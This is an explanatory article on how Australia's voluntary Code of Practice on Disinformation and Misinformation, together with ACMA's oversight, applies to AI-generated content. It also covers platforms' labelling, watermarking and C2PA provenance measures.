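# Generative AI under Australia's voluntary misinformation code: platform commitments and the regulator's assessments

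## What is the misinformation code, and what power does ACMA have over it?

The Australian Code of Practice on Disinformation and Misinformation is a voluntary code. Technology companies that adopt it commit to reducing the harm from false content on their services in Australia. The Digital Industry Group Inc. (DIGI), a technology industry association, wrote and administers the code. The Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), the federal regulator for broadcasting and telecommunications, oversees it and reports to the government on how well it works. Because Australia has no general law against online misinformation, the code is also the main framework under which companies account for false content made with generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video in response to a prompt).

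In December 2019, responding to the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission's inquiry into digital platforms, the government asked the platforms to write a voluntary code on disinformation and news quality. It asked ACMA to oversee the drafting and report back. DIGI wrote the code. It commissioned research from the Centre for Media Transition at the University of Technology Sydney, released a discussion paper in October 2020, and published the *Australian Code of Practice on Disinformation and Misinformation* (2021) on 22 February 2021. DIGI issued a revised code on 22 December 2022, after a review that year.

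### Definitions and commitments

Under the code, disinformation is content that is verifiably false, misleading or deceptive, spreads through inauthentic behaviour (such as spam or bulk posting by automated accounts), and is reasonably likely to cause harm as it spreads. Misinformation is also false and reasonably likely to cause harm, but a platform's users spread it, often legally and with no clear intent to hurt anyone.

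The code's definition of disinformation differs a little from everyday usage. ACMA's public advice, *Online disinformation and misinformation*, describes disinformation as misinformation that someone spreads deliberately, whereas the code's test is how the content spreads. Under the code, a fabricated video would be disinformation while a network of fake accounts pushed it, and misinformation once ordinary users shared it in good faith. The distinction matters because DIGI proposed in 2025 to limit the code to disinformation. One response to its review, the *Submission to the Australian Code of Practice on Disinformation and Misinformation*, strongly opposed the change.

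The code defines harm as a threat to democratic political and policymaking processes, or to public goods such as citizens' health, the protection of vulnerable groups, public safety and the environment. The 2021 text required the threat to be serious and imminent. The 2022 revision lowered the threshold by replacing "imminent" with "credible". For example, a falsehood that erodes trust in vaccines over several years can pose a credible threat even if it never poses an imminent one. The revised code still excluded private messaging and email.

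The commitments take the form of numbered outcomes, results that a company works towards by means of its own choosing.

| Outcome | What the signatory works towards | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Reducing the risk of harm from disinformation and misinformation | Mandatory |
| 1b | Telling users what content and behaviour it prohibits or manages | Optional |
| 1c | Giving users tools to report breaches of its policies | Optional |
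| 1d | Giving users general information on how it responds to reports | Optional |
| 1e | Informing users about recommender systems and giving them options (added in 2022) | Optional |
| 2 | Reducing the advertising income available to disinformation | Optional |
| 3 | Protecting its services against inauthentic behaviour | Optional |
| 4 | Helping users make informed choices about news and factual content | Optional |
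| 5 | Making the source of political advertising clearer | Optional |
| 6 | Supporting research into disinformation and misinformation | Optional |
| 7 | Publishing what it does under the code | Mandatory |

A company that joins the code, called a signatory, chooses which optional outcomes to accept and which of its services the commitments cover. Twitch, the live-streaming service, accepted everything except outcome 5, saying that it carries no political advertising. The larger companies report on their services separately. For example, Microsoft gives separate figures for LinkedIn and its advertising business, and Google does the same for YouTube and AdSense.

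Even the mandatory outcome 1a leaves the choice of measures open. ACMA's third report to government, *Digital platforms’ efforts under voluntary arrangements to combat misinformation and disinformation* (2024), described this flexibility as deliberate, with measures meant to be proportionate to the risk and suited to the service. One company may remove a false video, another may attach a warning label, and a third may show it to fewer people, and all three can meet the same commitment. But an outside observer then needs good data to tell whether any of these measures works.

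### The yearly reports

That data is supposed to come from transparency reports, which signatories publish each May to cover the previous calendar year. DIGI engages an independent reviewer to examine the reports before publication. Hal Crawford did this for the earlier rounds and wrote the Best Practice Transparency Reporting Guidelines on what a company's report should contain. Shaun Davies reviewed the reports published in 2025, according to DIGI's *Transparency reporting*. DIGI's annual report includes the reviewer's statement. But ACMA observed in 2024 that checking the accuracy of the companies' data appeared to fall outside the reviewer's role.

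A signatory whose service has more than one million monthly active users in Australia must report every year. Signatories with smaller services file one initial report and update it only when something material changes. The code does not require signatories to publish their user numbers, so ACMA found it difficult to work out which rule applied to each signatory.

ACMA reads the finished reports, compares them with earlier years and advises the government. It has done so five times, in June 2021, July 2023, September 2024, August 2025 and November 2026. In its 2023 advice, ACMA raised generative AI as a test of whether the code could keep up with new technology. It has also complained repeatedly about the quality of the companies' data.

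### Who has signed

Eight companies adopted the code in its first months: Google, Facebook (now Meta), Microsoft, Twitter (now X), TikTok, Redbubble, Apple and Adobe.

X is the only signatory to have been expelled from the code. Reset Australia, an advocacy group, complained in 2023 that X had removed the option for users to report political misinformation shortly before that October's referendum on an Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Voice to Parliament. The independent complaints sub-committee that DIGI had set up upheld the complaint. X had left users without a working channel for such reports and did not engage with the process, and the sub-committee withdrew X's signatory status in November 2023. Expulsion is the heaviest sanction available under the code. It embarrasses a company somewhat, but it also frees the company from the code's requirement to publish transparency reports.

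Twitch signed the code in February 2024 and Legitimate, which makes an AI tool for journalists, signed in May, bringing the total to nine. Legitimate was due to publish its first transparency report in May 2025. It was no longer a signatory by the time of ACMA's fourth report that August. The accompanying data release, ACMA's *Disinformation and misinformation*, lists eight signatories without it. DIGI (2025) listed the same eight on 30 September 2025, when it opened a new review of the code.

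By November 2026 the code had seven signatories: Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Redbubble, TikTok and Twitch. Adobe had left during the previous fourteen months. Neither Adobe nor Legitimate appears to have given a public reason for leaving, and DIGI and ACMA don't appear to have either. Adobe is probably not retreating from such codes in general, since it filed its *Report March 2026* (2026) under the European Union's equivalent and affirmed its support for that code's aims. Adobe has a modest place in Australian social life, but its departure matters for synthetic media because it makes the image generator Firefly.

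### What ACMA can compel

ACMA cannot compel signatories to do anything under the code. In its public advice, it says that it has no power to act on complaints from the public or to enforce compliance. Someone who believes that a signatory has materially breached its commitments must complain to DIGI, which does not consider complaints about individual posts. ACMA can assess reports, publish criticism, write to companies and advise ministers.

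Two episodes in ACMA's 2024 report illustrate the limits of asking companies for information by letter. In 2023 the regulator wrote to companies, including ten that had not then signed the code, to ask how they would handle misinformation about the Voice referendum. Of those ten, Reddit, Spotify, Snap, Tumblr, Twitch and Yahoo replied, but Discord, Pinterest, Telegram and WeChat did not. In April 2024, after the stabbings at Bondi Junction and at a church in Wakeley, both in Sydney, ACMA asked signatories and six large non-signatories what they had done about false claims circulating online. Its list of companies that answered omits X, Telegram and the signatory Redbubble. The replies it received varied in how much they disclosed.

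In July 2024 Britain's regulator, Ofcom, fined TikTok £1.875 million for failing to answer a request for data accurately. By contrast, when ACMA found figures in TikTok's Australian report that appeared to be global numbers labelled as Australian, it could only say so publicly.

ACMA saw this problem early. In its first report, in June 2021, it asked the government for two sets of powers. The first would let it gather information and make rules about what records platforms must keep. The second was a set of reserve powers to register industry codes, enforce them, and write binding standards if a voluntary code failed. The government released a draft bill along these lines in June 2023 and brought a revised version, the Communications Legislation Amendment (Combatting Misinformation and Disinformation) Bill, to Parliament in September 2024. The bill's information powers would have applied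 even to companies that had never signed the code, closing the gap left by X's expulsion.

The bill lasted about ten weeks. On 19 September, the Senate referred it to its Environment and Communications Legislation Committee, which gave organisations until 30 September to make submissions. The committee published 105 submissions and received about 30,000 other contributions. Much of the opposition concerned the bill's definitions. In the committee's *Nationals Senators Additional Comments*, senators who opposed the bill reported that witnesses had repeatedly called its terms vague, broad and subjective, and one witness warned that loose definitions would let officials act on their own biases.

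That is the opponents' account of the hearings, but their worry is reasonable. A phrase like "reasonably likely to cause harm" is workable in a voluntary code, because a company that reads it too broadly answers only to its users. If the same phrase carried penalties, a cautious company would have a reason to remove lawful speech. Supporters could reply that the bill dealt with platforms' systems and records and gave ACMA no general power to order platforms to remove individual posts. On 24 November 2024 the communications minister, Michelle Rowland, announced that the government would abandon the bill because it could not pass the Senate. ACMA's powers over the code have not changed since.

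### Two laws alongside the code

Parliament did legislate on online harm two years later. On 25 November 2026, So's *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* reported that Parliament had passed a law requiring online services to take measures to keep their users safe. The law covers social media, games, apps and AI chatbots, according to Telecompaper's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care legislation for online platforms*. Its regulator is the eSafety Commissioner, a separate office from ACMA. MacroBusiness' *Labor's internet censorship bill passes lower house* (2026), which attacked the bill as a means of policing opinion, also identified the Commissioner as its central regulator.

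The new law probably does not reach misinformation as such. The duty is to protect users from "seriously harmful" material and conduct. The Point's *What is the Digital Duty of Care, and will it work?* (2026), an explainer published a week before the final vote, gives as examples child sexual abuse material, deepfake nudes, revenge porn, and the encouragement of violence, self-harm or terrorism. In its framework paper, *Digital Duty of Care for Australia* (May 2026), the Australian Government had aimed the duty at the kinds of harm that the Online Safety Act's complaint schemes already covered. The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's report on the bill, *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), discusses the harm definitions under three headings, none of which is misinformation: seriously harmful material, material harmful to children, and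 excluded material. None of this is conclusive, since a false post that incites violence can still fall under the duty.

The minister also cannot add misinformation to the list by regulation. An early draft would have allowed this, but The Point reports that the government removed the power after a public backlash, so extending the list now requires an amendment to the Act. One category remains open-ended, covering other material that may cause serious harm to children. As a result, an AI-generated fake nude of a real person falls under a statute that provides for removal notices, but an AI-generated video of a politician announcing a false polling date would ordinarily remain a matter for the voluntary code.

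ACMA does hold powers over commercial radio, and on 10 February 2026 it registered new rules for the sector that include disclosure of AI use, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Australian Communications and Media Authority adopted Commercial Radio Code of Practice*. Stations must tell listeners when a synthetic voice hosts a regularly scheduled program. The rules took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commercial Radio Code of Practice including AI transparency requirement enters into force*.

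The radio industry also writes its own code, but broadcasting law lets ACMA refuse to register it, investigate breaches, and impose a standard if the code fails. ACMA requested similar reserve powers over digital platforms in 2021. A radio station that uses a synthetic presenter therefore must disclose this, and ACMA can investigate if the station doesn't, whereas a platform that carries the same voice in a video sets its own labelling policy.

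## How did generative AI come under the code?

The code has covered AI-generated content since its first version. In the 2021 text, DIGI defined "digital content", the material the code applies to, as content that people can see on a signatory's platform and that targets Australian users. The definition expressly includes content produced, manipulated or modified by "an artificial intelligence algorithm" or other automated means. The revision of December 2022, three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, kept this wording. The 2021 definitions and commitments do not use the words "deepfake" (a realistic fake of a person saying or doing something they did not) or "synthetic media" (images, audio or video that AI has made or substantially altered), but the definition of digital content plainly covers deepfakes because an algorithm produces or modifies them.

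But this definition covers AI content only on the same terms as other content. The usual tests of falsity, spread and likely harm apply, and a signatory has no duty to treat an image differently because a machine made it. The 2021 text does not require companies to label AI images. The optional measures it gives as examples under outcome 1a do include tools for checking where a file came from and showing users metadata about its source, both of which suit synthetic media well.

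### Applying the definitions

If a network of fake accounts spread a deepfake of a party leader announcing the wrong polling date, the code would cover it as disinformation because the network's conduct falls under "inauthentic behaviours". Harm would be easy to show, because the code's definition of harm includes voting misinformation as an example. Every signatory must therefore have measures that reduce the risk from such a video, and those that accepted outcome 3 must also act against the fake accounts.

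The 2021 text excludes satire and parody made in good faith, so a comedian's deepfake of the same politician would normally fall outside it. It also excludes political advertising and content that a registered party has authorised, unless a signatory decides that the way the material spreads clearly makes it disinformation. If a party put a misleading deepfake of an opponent in a paid advertisement, the code would mainly address whether viewers could tell who was behind it. This is a considerable gap because much of the worry about deepfakes concerns elections.

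If someone believes an AI-generated photograph of a flooded evacuation route and shares it to warn the neighbours, the code also covers this as misinformation. The sharer's sincerity makes no difference because the harm need not be clearly intended, but the likely harm matters. A false picture of an evacuation route threatens public safety, whereas a fake photograph of a shark swimming down a suburban street probably doesn't, even if it fools many people.

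Although the code covers the photograph, it doesn't oblige a platform to do much about it. Under the 2021 text, signatories need not delete lawful content solely because it is false, or indicate whether what their users upload is true. A platform could leave the photograph up without a label, show it to fewer people, and still meet its commitment.

The code's definitions don't fit a chatbot's false answers well. Such an answer probably counts as digital content, since an algorithm produced it and a platform delivered it. But content is misinformation only if users propagate it, and disinformation only if it spreads among users through inauthentic behaviour. When a chatbot tells one person the wrong polling date, its answer meets neither condition. If that person posts the answer on Facebook, the post can be misinformation, but the chatbot's original reply is still outside the code.

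The 2021 scope clause supports the same reading, since it applies the commitments to services that deliver user-generated content or content that search engines return and rank in response to queries. The 2022 revision broadened this clause, but covering more services makes little difference if a generated answer doesn't meet the definition of misinformation. The 2021 text also excludes software designed for a specific organisation's use, which would rule out a chatbot that a company builds for its own staff.

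An AI summary at the top of a page of search results is a harder case. The code covers search engines, and the summary responds to a query. But the 2021 glossary describes a search engine as returning "a set of links to websites", and the summary is new text written by the search company's own model. Google or Microsoft could argue that nobody ranked this text and no user propagated it. A critic could reply that users don't propagate ordinary search results either, so such a strict reading would make the code's references to search engines pointless. The critic's reading is probably closer to the code's purpose, and the company's to its wording. DIGI's complaints sub-committee might one day have to decide, but it had considered only two complaints by the time of ACMA's 2024 report.

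### ACMA's advice in July 2023

ACMA first pressed the industry on generative AI in its second report to government. The report found that the industry needed to review the code's scope and its ability to adapt quickly to changes such as generative AI (ACMA, 2023). In advice quoted by Gizmodo Australia (2023), ACMA saw an increased risk that people would use generative AI to produce and spread false content at scale. It warned that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could mimic authoritative sources and affect democratic processes by spreading false information or propaganda in bulk. Image generators such as DALL-E could supply fake pictures to support a false story.

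ACMA "strongly" recommended that DIGI and the signatories consider whether the code adequately addressed generative AI and its impacts. Most of the risks ACMA named involve people making false content with AI tools and then spreading it, which the code's definitions already covered. For those risks, it was still unclear whether the signatories' measures could cope with the volume of content.

The regulator also knew that chatbots themselves could give false answers. In the same month, it made a joint submission to the government's consultation on safe and responsible AI with the competition, privacy and online safety regulators, its partners in the Digital Platform Regulators Forum (DP-REG). The regulators observed that Australians were starting to rely on chatbots for authoritative answers, and that these services often gave wrong answers that sounded authoritative. They also cited a finding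 by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, that AI-generated sites carrying false articles had reached hundreds of thousands of followers on social media.

DP-REG then said the code required safeguards against misinformation and disinformation, but did not explain how those safeguards would apply to a chatbot's reply. The regulators wanted the government to strengthen existing frameworks where it found gaps before considering a separate regime for AI. Under that approach, somebody would have to amend the code or find another existing rule that fitted.

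ACMA also advised the industry to consider whether it needed additional processes, outside the code's formal reviews, for rapidly emerging issues. The 2021 code provides for a review after twelve months and then every two years, and generative AI can change a great deal between reviews. The code's text already recognises that measures may evolve with technological developments. A signatory could therefore start labelling AI images without an amendment to the code, but adding a shared commitment to label them would require one.

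### A request in the reporting guidelines

DIGI responded in March 2024, about eight months later. According to ACMA's 2024 report, DIGI asked the code's independent reviewer to revise the Best Practice Transparency Reporting Guidelines. The reviewer was to add requests for clear explanations of major policy changes and for specific information about efforts to combat misinformation made with generative AI, update the table of signatories, and highlight areas for improvement, including key performance indicators. DIGI attributed the changes partly to ACMA's 2023 recommendations. The signatories received the guidelines before they drafted their reports for 2023, and Google, Meta and TikTok included material on AI.

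A request in these guidelines is much weaker than a commitment in the code. A signatory that accepts an outcome under the code promises to work towards it, and can be removed from the code for a serious breach, as X was. The guidelines cover what a signatory reports afterwards, so a company that had done nothing about deepfakes could satisfy the new request by reporting that it had done nothing.

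Public reporting is a mandatory commitment, and in the 2021 text signatories promised to develop a guideline that would "inform" their later reports. A company that left generative AI out of its report altogether might therefore face a complaint that the report was inadequate. Because that complaint would be about disclosure, upholding it would improve the report but not necessarily the company's policy.

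Still, the change showed that DIGI could respond to a new technology between reviews. ACMA noted another procedural change that DIGI made at around the same time, under which signatories would update the code's administration sub-committee on material changes to their services and relevant policies. A company that added an image generator to its social network would presumably have to mention it. These updates give the sub-committee, which includes signatories and independent members, earlier warning, but they do not inform the public directly.

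Meanwhile, a review that could have amended the code was due in 2024 under the code's two-year timetable, but the signatories deferred it. DIGI explained that the status of the government's draft misinformation bill was unclear and that it would be better to hold the review when the regulatory position was more certain. ACMA called this reasonable in the circumstances. It also said that the delay raised its expectations of the next review, and that incremental improvements would not be enough to show that voluntary arrangements could protect the community.

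The companies' reasoning is understandable, since a new statute might have made a newly negotiated code obsolete within months. As a result, however, ACMA's 2023 question about the code's scope went without a formal answer for two years, while image, voice and video generators improved greatly.

### The 2025 review

The bill's collapse in November 2024 removed the reason for waiting. In June 2025, DIGI said in *Tech companies release latest data on misinformation fight under Australian code* (2025) that it planned to review the code in the second half of the year and consider ACMA's recommendations on reporting, governance and complaints. The consultation ran from 30 September to 3 November. On its consultation page, *Australian Code of Practice on Disinformation and Misinformation Review* (2025), DIGI promised to comprehensively examine the code's scope and possible improvements to its governance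 and oversight. The page's short description does not mention AI.

DIGI's discussion paper asked the public whether to narrow the code to disinformation and drop misinformation. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) identified this as the paper's primary question. Two years earlier, ACMA had asked whether the code was broad enough for generative AI.

There is a respectable case for narrowing the code to inauthentic behaviour, and much of it is already in the code's 2021 preamble. DIGI observed there that terms such as "misinformation" mean different things to different people and can become politically charged when people use them against opponents on questions where reasonable people disagree. Inauthentic behaviour is less contentious because a platform can often detect a network of fake accounts from the way they register and post, without first ruling on a disputed claim about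 vaccines or energy policy. A narrower code would also keep companies further away from the sincere speech of ordinary users. Interference with that speech was a large part of what worried opponents of the 2024 bill. But platforms would still have to make some judgements about truth, because the definition of disinformation has its own test of falsity.

Media researchers Tanya Notley, Sora Park, Michael Dezuanni and T.J. Thomson argued against the change in their *Submission to the Australian Code of Practice on Disinformation and Misinformation*. They said that once ordinary users have shared a false item across several platforms, it is extremely hard, and perhaps impossible, to tell which category it belongs to. They also argued that both kinds of falsehood can damage individuals and society, whatever the intent behind them.

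They supported this with national surveys. About 45% of adults said they regularly encountered misinformation online, and 80% said its spread on social media needed addressing. Of those who wanted action, 91% thought platforms should monitor, label and remove misinformation, or roughly 73% of all adults. More than 2,000 adults took a separate test of their ability to verify information, and only 3% passed. Of those who had said they were confident in their ability, 40% scored zero.

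The survey results show that people want platforms to act, but not that the code's coverage of misinformation has changed what platforms do. The test results seem more relevant to AI-generated images, since people so bad at checking information will share many convincing fakes in good faith. Notley and colleagues think the code should, if anything, expand to give users more control over their feeds and more information about why they see what they see.

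According to UTS, ACMA called for the code to include both categories when DIGI was first drafting it. In its own submission, the university's Centre for Media Transition described the code as the only instrument left in the field (UTS, 2025). If that is right, anything DIGI removed from the code would have no dedicated framework.

Bailo, Flew, Nicholls and colleagues proposed a different kind of change in their *Submission to the 2025 Review of the Australian Code of Practice* (2025). They argued that the code conflates the harm a person suffers from exposure to dangerous content with the collective harm from a decline in the general quality of information, and that the two need different policies. The distinction is useful for generative AI because ten thousand cheaply made fake photographs might each fall short of the code's threshold of a serious and credible threat, but together make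 it much harder for people to trust real ones.

ACMA said in 2024 that it expected to make another submission to the review. In November 2025 it released survey research, *Majority Australians encountering misinformation online* (2025), which it described as timely for DIGI's work. The survey found that 23% of adults had reported their most recent encounter with misinformation to the platform, up from 20% a year earlier. Of those who knew the outcome, 30% were told that the content did not breach the platform's guidelines, down from 52% the year before. Under outcome 1c of the code, signatories commit to giving users a way to report such content. Removing misinformation from the code would limit that commitment to disinformation.

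Under the proposed change, the code would no longer cover the neighbour's post of the AI photograph of the flooded evacuation route, however dangerous it was, because the neighbour shared it sincerely, without any inauthentic behaviour. The code would still cover the same photograph wherever fake accounts were pushing it. It might also still cover whoever made the photograph, because the 2021 definition of inauthentic behaviour extends to conduct intended to encourage users to propagate content. But a platform would have to establish that intention, and by then the photograph might be circulating entirely among people who believed it. A chatbot's false answer that a user reposted in good faith would be treated the same way.

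Platforms could keep their own rules against fakes shared by people who believe they are real, since the code lets signatories go further than it requires. Meta or TikTok might not change anything in the first year. But the code would no longer require them to make public commitments about these fakes or report what they had done about them, and they could later drop their rules without breaching the code.

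It is unclear what DIGI decided. In March 2026 DIGI still said on its review page that it was considering participants' feedback and would post an update when it had an announcement. In June 2026 ACMA's public advice still listed the code under its existing name, with eight signatories. The unchanged name is weak evidence that misinformation was still in scope then, since a code limited to disinformation would probably have been renamed.

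## What do the signatories say they do about AI-generated content?

The measures that signatories report for AI-generated content mostly involve labels and data attached to files. The reports for 2023 were the first written after the reporting guidelines requested this information. In them, Google described a YouTube rule requiring creators to disclose synthetic content, and Meta and TikTok described new labels for content that AI had generated or significantly altered. ACMA recorded these measures under outcome 1a. According to DIGI, the reports for 2024 added watermarks, election measures and more provenance tools, which record a file's origin and editing history. In later statements, Google and TikTok describe wider use of the same tools.

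### How a label gets onto a post

The simplest method is to ask uploaders whether their content is AI-generated. YouTube asks creators about synthetic content when they upload a video, then shows viewers a notice. TikTok requires creators to label realistic AI-generated images, audio and video, according to ITWeb, a South African technology news site. Press accounts of Meta's policy before the 2025 federal election differ. Giannini's *Meta to mark AI, deepfakes to shield election integrity* reported that Meta would require a disclaimer on AI-generated posts, while Mediaweek's *Meta's election strategy* reported that Meta would only encourage users to disclose.

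Declarations work when users know that their content is AI-generated and are willing to say so. Someone who fakes a video of a candidate to mislead voters has no reason to declare it, and someone who reposts a fake flood photograph may not know that AI made it. A platform can penalise people who don't disclose, but it first has to identify the content as AI-generated some other way.

Platforms have more control over advertisers. Meta requires advertisers to disclose when an ad about elections, politics or social issues contains realistic images, video or audio digitally created or altered to show, for example, a real person saying something they never said. Google has required a similar disclosure from election advertisers since late 2023. It also verifies their identity, as Google's *How we’re supporting the upcoming Australian federal election* explains, so it knows whom to hold responsible.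 When an advertiser makes a photorealistic ad with Meta's AI tools, Meta can label it without a disclosure from the advertiser because its own system produced the image.

If an uploader doesn't disclose that they used AI, the platform can look for evidence in the file. Meta adds an "AI info" label when it detects signals of AI, according to AdNews' *Meta's plans to deal with misinformation during Australia's federal election*. Many image generators record in a file's metadata that AI made it, and a platform's software can read this at upload and attach a label. Giannini listed Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Adobe, Midjourney and Shutterstock as the companies whose generated images Meta would label.

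This method fails if the generator doesn't add a note or if somebody removes it. A screenshot doesn't keep the original's metadata. People who run a freely downloadable image model on their own computers can usually turn off the marking.

Automated detection examines the picture or sound itself. Some detectors look for a watermark, a pattern too faint for people to notice that the generator spreads through the image or audio. A watermark can survive cropping and compression that would destroy metadata, but a detector finds only the watermarks it was built to recognise. Other detectors are classifiers, which estimate from the content alone whether AI made it. They work even if the generator doesn't mark its output, but they sometimes flag authentic content as AI-generated and miss content that AI made.

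Even a good classifier can mislabel many genuine posts. Suppose 100,000 of a million posts are AI-generated, and a classifier catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would label 90,000 AI-generated posts correctly and 45,000 genuine ones incorrectly, so a third of its labels would be wrong. The platform could require stronger evidence before labelling a post, but it would miss more AI-generated posts.

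Even a correct AI label does not indicate whether the content is true. An accurate AI-drawn diagram of a cyclone would get a label, but a real photograph of an old flood with a false caption would not. Viewers may also assume that a picture without a label is genuine. Meta uses separate warning labels for falsehoods that its fact-checking partners have identified. In 2023 it applied these to about 9.2 million pieces of content on Facebook in Australia, counting reshares, but the figure does not separate out AI-generated items.

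Australians seem to be noticing more AI labels. In ACMA's *How we encounter misinformation* (2025), 43% of adults who had encountered misinformation said the platform had labelled the most recent example. More of them than in 2024 recalled a label saying AI had created it. The survey relies on people's memories and their own judgement of what was misinformation, so it can't show what proportion of AI-generated content the platforms label.

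### Provenance data and C2PA

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe led, publishes a technical standard for recording a file's history. The record appears to users as Content Credentials, which Adobe (2024) compared to a nutrition label.

Suppose a designer generates a picture of a flooded street in Adobe's Firefly. The software writes a record that an AI tool made the image. It includes a hash, a short code calculated from the picture that would no longer match if anyone changed it. The software then signs the record with a secret cryptographic key and attaches a certificate identifying the signer. If the designer later darkens the sky in Photoshop, Photoshop can add a second signed record that refers to the first.

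When someone uploads the file, a platform that supports the standard recalculates the hash and checks the signature. If the hash matches and the signature is valid, nobody has altered the picture or the record since the signing, and the platform can attach an AI label. But the signature doesn't prove that the picture is truthful. A camera that supports C2PA would produce a valid record for a photograph of a fake image on a computer screen.

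Many websites strip Content Credentials metadata when they compress an upload, and anyone can remove it in seconds. In a presentation to US state legislators, Adobe (2024) described Content Credentials as opt-in, so many files never have them. A photograph without credentials might be fake or just come from an ordinary phone.

Adobe combines the signed metadata with an invisible watermark and a digital fingerprint, as RTTNews' *Adobe Introduces Content Authenticity App For Creators* reported. A fingerprint is a compact description of the image that software can match even after small changes to the image. If someone strips the metadata, a platform can use the watermark or fingerprint to look up a stored copy of the record, provided that a copy exists and the platform checks for it.

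Several signatories have adopted the standard to some degree. TikTok became the first platform to begin implementing Content Credentials in the second half of 2024, according to Greer (2025), one of its policy directors. Google and Meta joined the coalition that year, and Microsoft had helped found it in 2021. Members' services don't necessarily preserve and display the data. ACMA's *Digital platforms’ efforts under voluntary arrangements to combat disinformation and misinformation* (2026), a summary of its fourth report, said only that "some signatories" were adopting C2PA.

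In its report for 2023, Adobe said that 200 million assets had been created with Content Credentials worldwide. That total can include photographs and ordinary design work as well as AI images, and many of the files may have lost their credentials before reaching a viewer. The next year, Adobe reported that its Content Authenticity Initiative, a separate group that promotes the standard, had more than 4,500 members worldwide. Adobe has since left the code.

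Google's "About this image" feature can help even when a file has no credentials. It shows people who find a picture through Google Search information about its history, such as when Google first indexed it and how other websites describe it. A user can quickly find out, for example, that a supposed photograph of today's flood appeared online three years ago. The feature is less useful for a newly generated picture, which has no history to check, and it helps only people who are suspicious enough to look a picture up.

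Google also has its own watermark, SynthID, which it extended to text and video in 2024. Massin's *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (July 2026) lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as partners in Google's work on AI transparency. A single detector becomes more useful as more generators use the same watermark. Apple's participation would probably not appear in its Australian reports, since its commitments under the code cover only Apple News.

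### Rules on deepfakes and the 2025 election

Meta (2026) told an Australian parliamentary committee on climate misinformation that its content rules apply to posts whether or not AI generated them. In 2024, ACMA found that YouTube, Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Redbubble, TikTok and Twitch all had policies to remove some harmful misinformation, including false information about elections. A deepfake of a party leader announcing the wrong polling date would therefore probably be removed for the same reason as a typed post with the wrong date.

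A deepfake of a candidate taking a bribe is a harder case because it gives no false information about voting. Before the 2025 election, Meta planned to remove deepfakes that broke its rules or show them to fewer people, according to Daily Times' *Meta takes steps to reduce misinformation before Australian election*. It also said it might add a more prominent label to altered content that created a high risk of deceiving the public on an important matter. Meta decides what counts as high risk, so a candidate could not be sure that it would give the video this label or remove it.

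The candidate could personally ask YouTube to remove the video, because in 2024 YouTube expanded its privacy complaints process to cover AI-generated or altered content that looks or sounds like the person complaining. But the candidate would have to find the video and wait for a decision, perhaps in the last days of a campaign. A fake video of a riot at an unnamed polling place might have no identifiable victim to complain. YouTube may keep a video that breaks its misinformation rules if the uploader adds context for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes, so a news program could show the bribery video while explaining that it was fake.

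TikTok has a specific policy on edited media and AI-generated content. It removed 13,369 videos under that policy in South Africa in one quarter, according to ITWeb. DIGI gave no equivalent Australian figure in its summary of the reports for 2024.

Australia held its federal election on 3 May 2025. The transparency reports released that June covered 2024, so they described preparations for the election and work on elections elsewhere. Microsoft reported that it had set up a dedicated contact point in Australia for urgent problems, trained more than 150 people to combat misinformation, and launched a website for reporting deceptive AI election content. The training figure is Australian, but it measures preparation and doesn't show how many deepfakes people reported.

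Google's election plan included a searchable library of political ads, showing who paid for each ad, how much they spent and whom they targeted. Google updates the library daily, but with a lag of three or four days, so an ad that first ran two days before polling day might not appear until after the vote. The library helps researchers and journalists study a campaign, but is of limited use against a last-minute deepfake.

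Before the vote, Meta's head of policy in Australia, Cheryl Seeto, played down AI's role in past elections, saying that AI content about elections, politics and social issues had made up less than 1% of all fact-checked misinformation, Mediaweek reported. The figure comes from earlier elections outside Australia.

The figure is some evidence against the more alarming predictions about deepfakes in those elections. But fact-checkers examine only a small proportion of posts, and they may miss convincing fakes. The number of items is also a poor measure of their influence, since one deepfake can reach more people than a thousand false text posts. Image and video generators have also improved a great deal since then.

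### The 2024 Tech Accord

Twenty technology companies signed the Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections at the Munich Security Conference in February 2024. They included Adobe, Amazon (which owns Twitch), Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok. X also signed, three months after its expulsion from the Australian code. Apple and Redbubble were not among the twenty.

The accord is narrower than the Australian code but more specific about AI. It covers deceptive AI-generated audio, video and images of candidates, election officials and other important people in an election, as well as AI content that gives voters false information about when, where or how to vote. The companies promised to develop tools such as watermarks and provenance data, try to detect deceptive election content on their services, respond to it appropriately, and tell the public what they were doing. The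 promises are voluntary, and the accord sets no penalty for breaking them.

The accord's value to Australian voters is hard to judge. Its title refers to 2024, when Australia had no federal election. Meta still cited the accord in its plans for the 2025 election and in its letter to the parliamentary committee in January 2026. Much of what the companies promised, including labels and provenance tools, also appears in their reports under the Australian code. The accord may have encouraged that work, but some of it was already under way when they signed.

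### What the companies count

The table below lists the measures and figures on AI-generated content. ACMA recorded the labels of Google, Meta and TikTok under outcome 1a. The outcomes shown for Adobe and Microsoft are the closest matches by subject. A dash in the last column means neither ACMA's 2024 report nor DIGI's 2025 summary gives a figure.

| Company | Main measures | Code outcome | Figure |
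|---|---|---|---|
| Google | YouTube disclosure rule and removal requests, "About this image", SynthID, C2PA | 1a | – |
| Meta | Labels, advertiser disclosure | 1a | AI content on elections, politics and social issues under 1% of fact-checked misinformation (past elections, not Australian) |
| TikTok | Creator labels, watermarks, C2PA | 1a | 1.3 billion videos labelled (global) |
| Adobe (has since left the code) | Content Credentials | 4 | 200 million assets with credentials (global) |
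| Microsoft | Website for reporting deceptive AI election content | 1c | – |
| Apple, Redbubble, Twitch | None described | – | – |

TikTok's figure of 1.3 billion, reported by ITWeb, counts labels attached with the help of creator declarations, watermarks and C2PA data. It shows that TikTok labels AI content on a very large scale, but not whether it catches most AI videos, because there is no estimate of how many went unlabelled.

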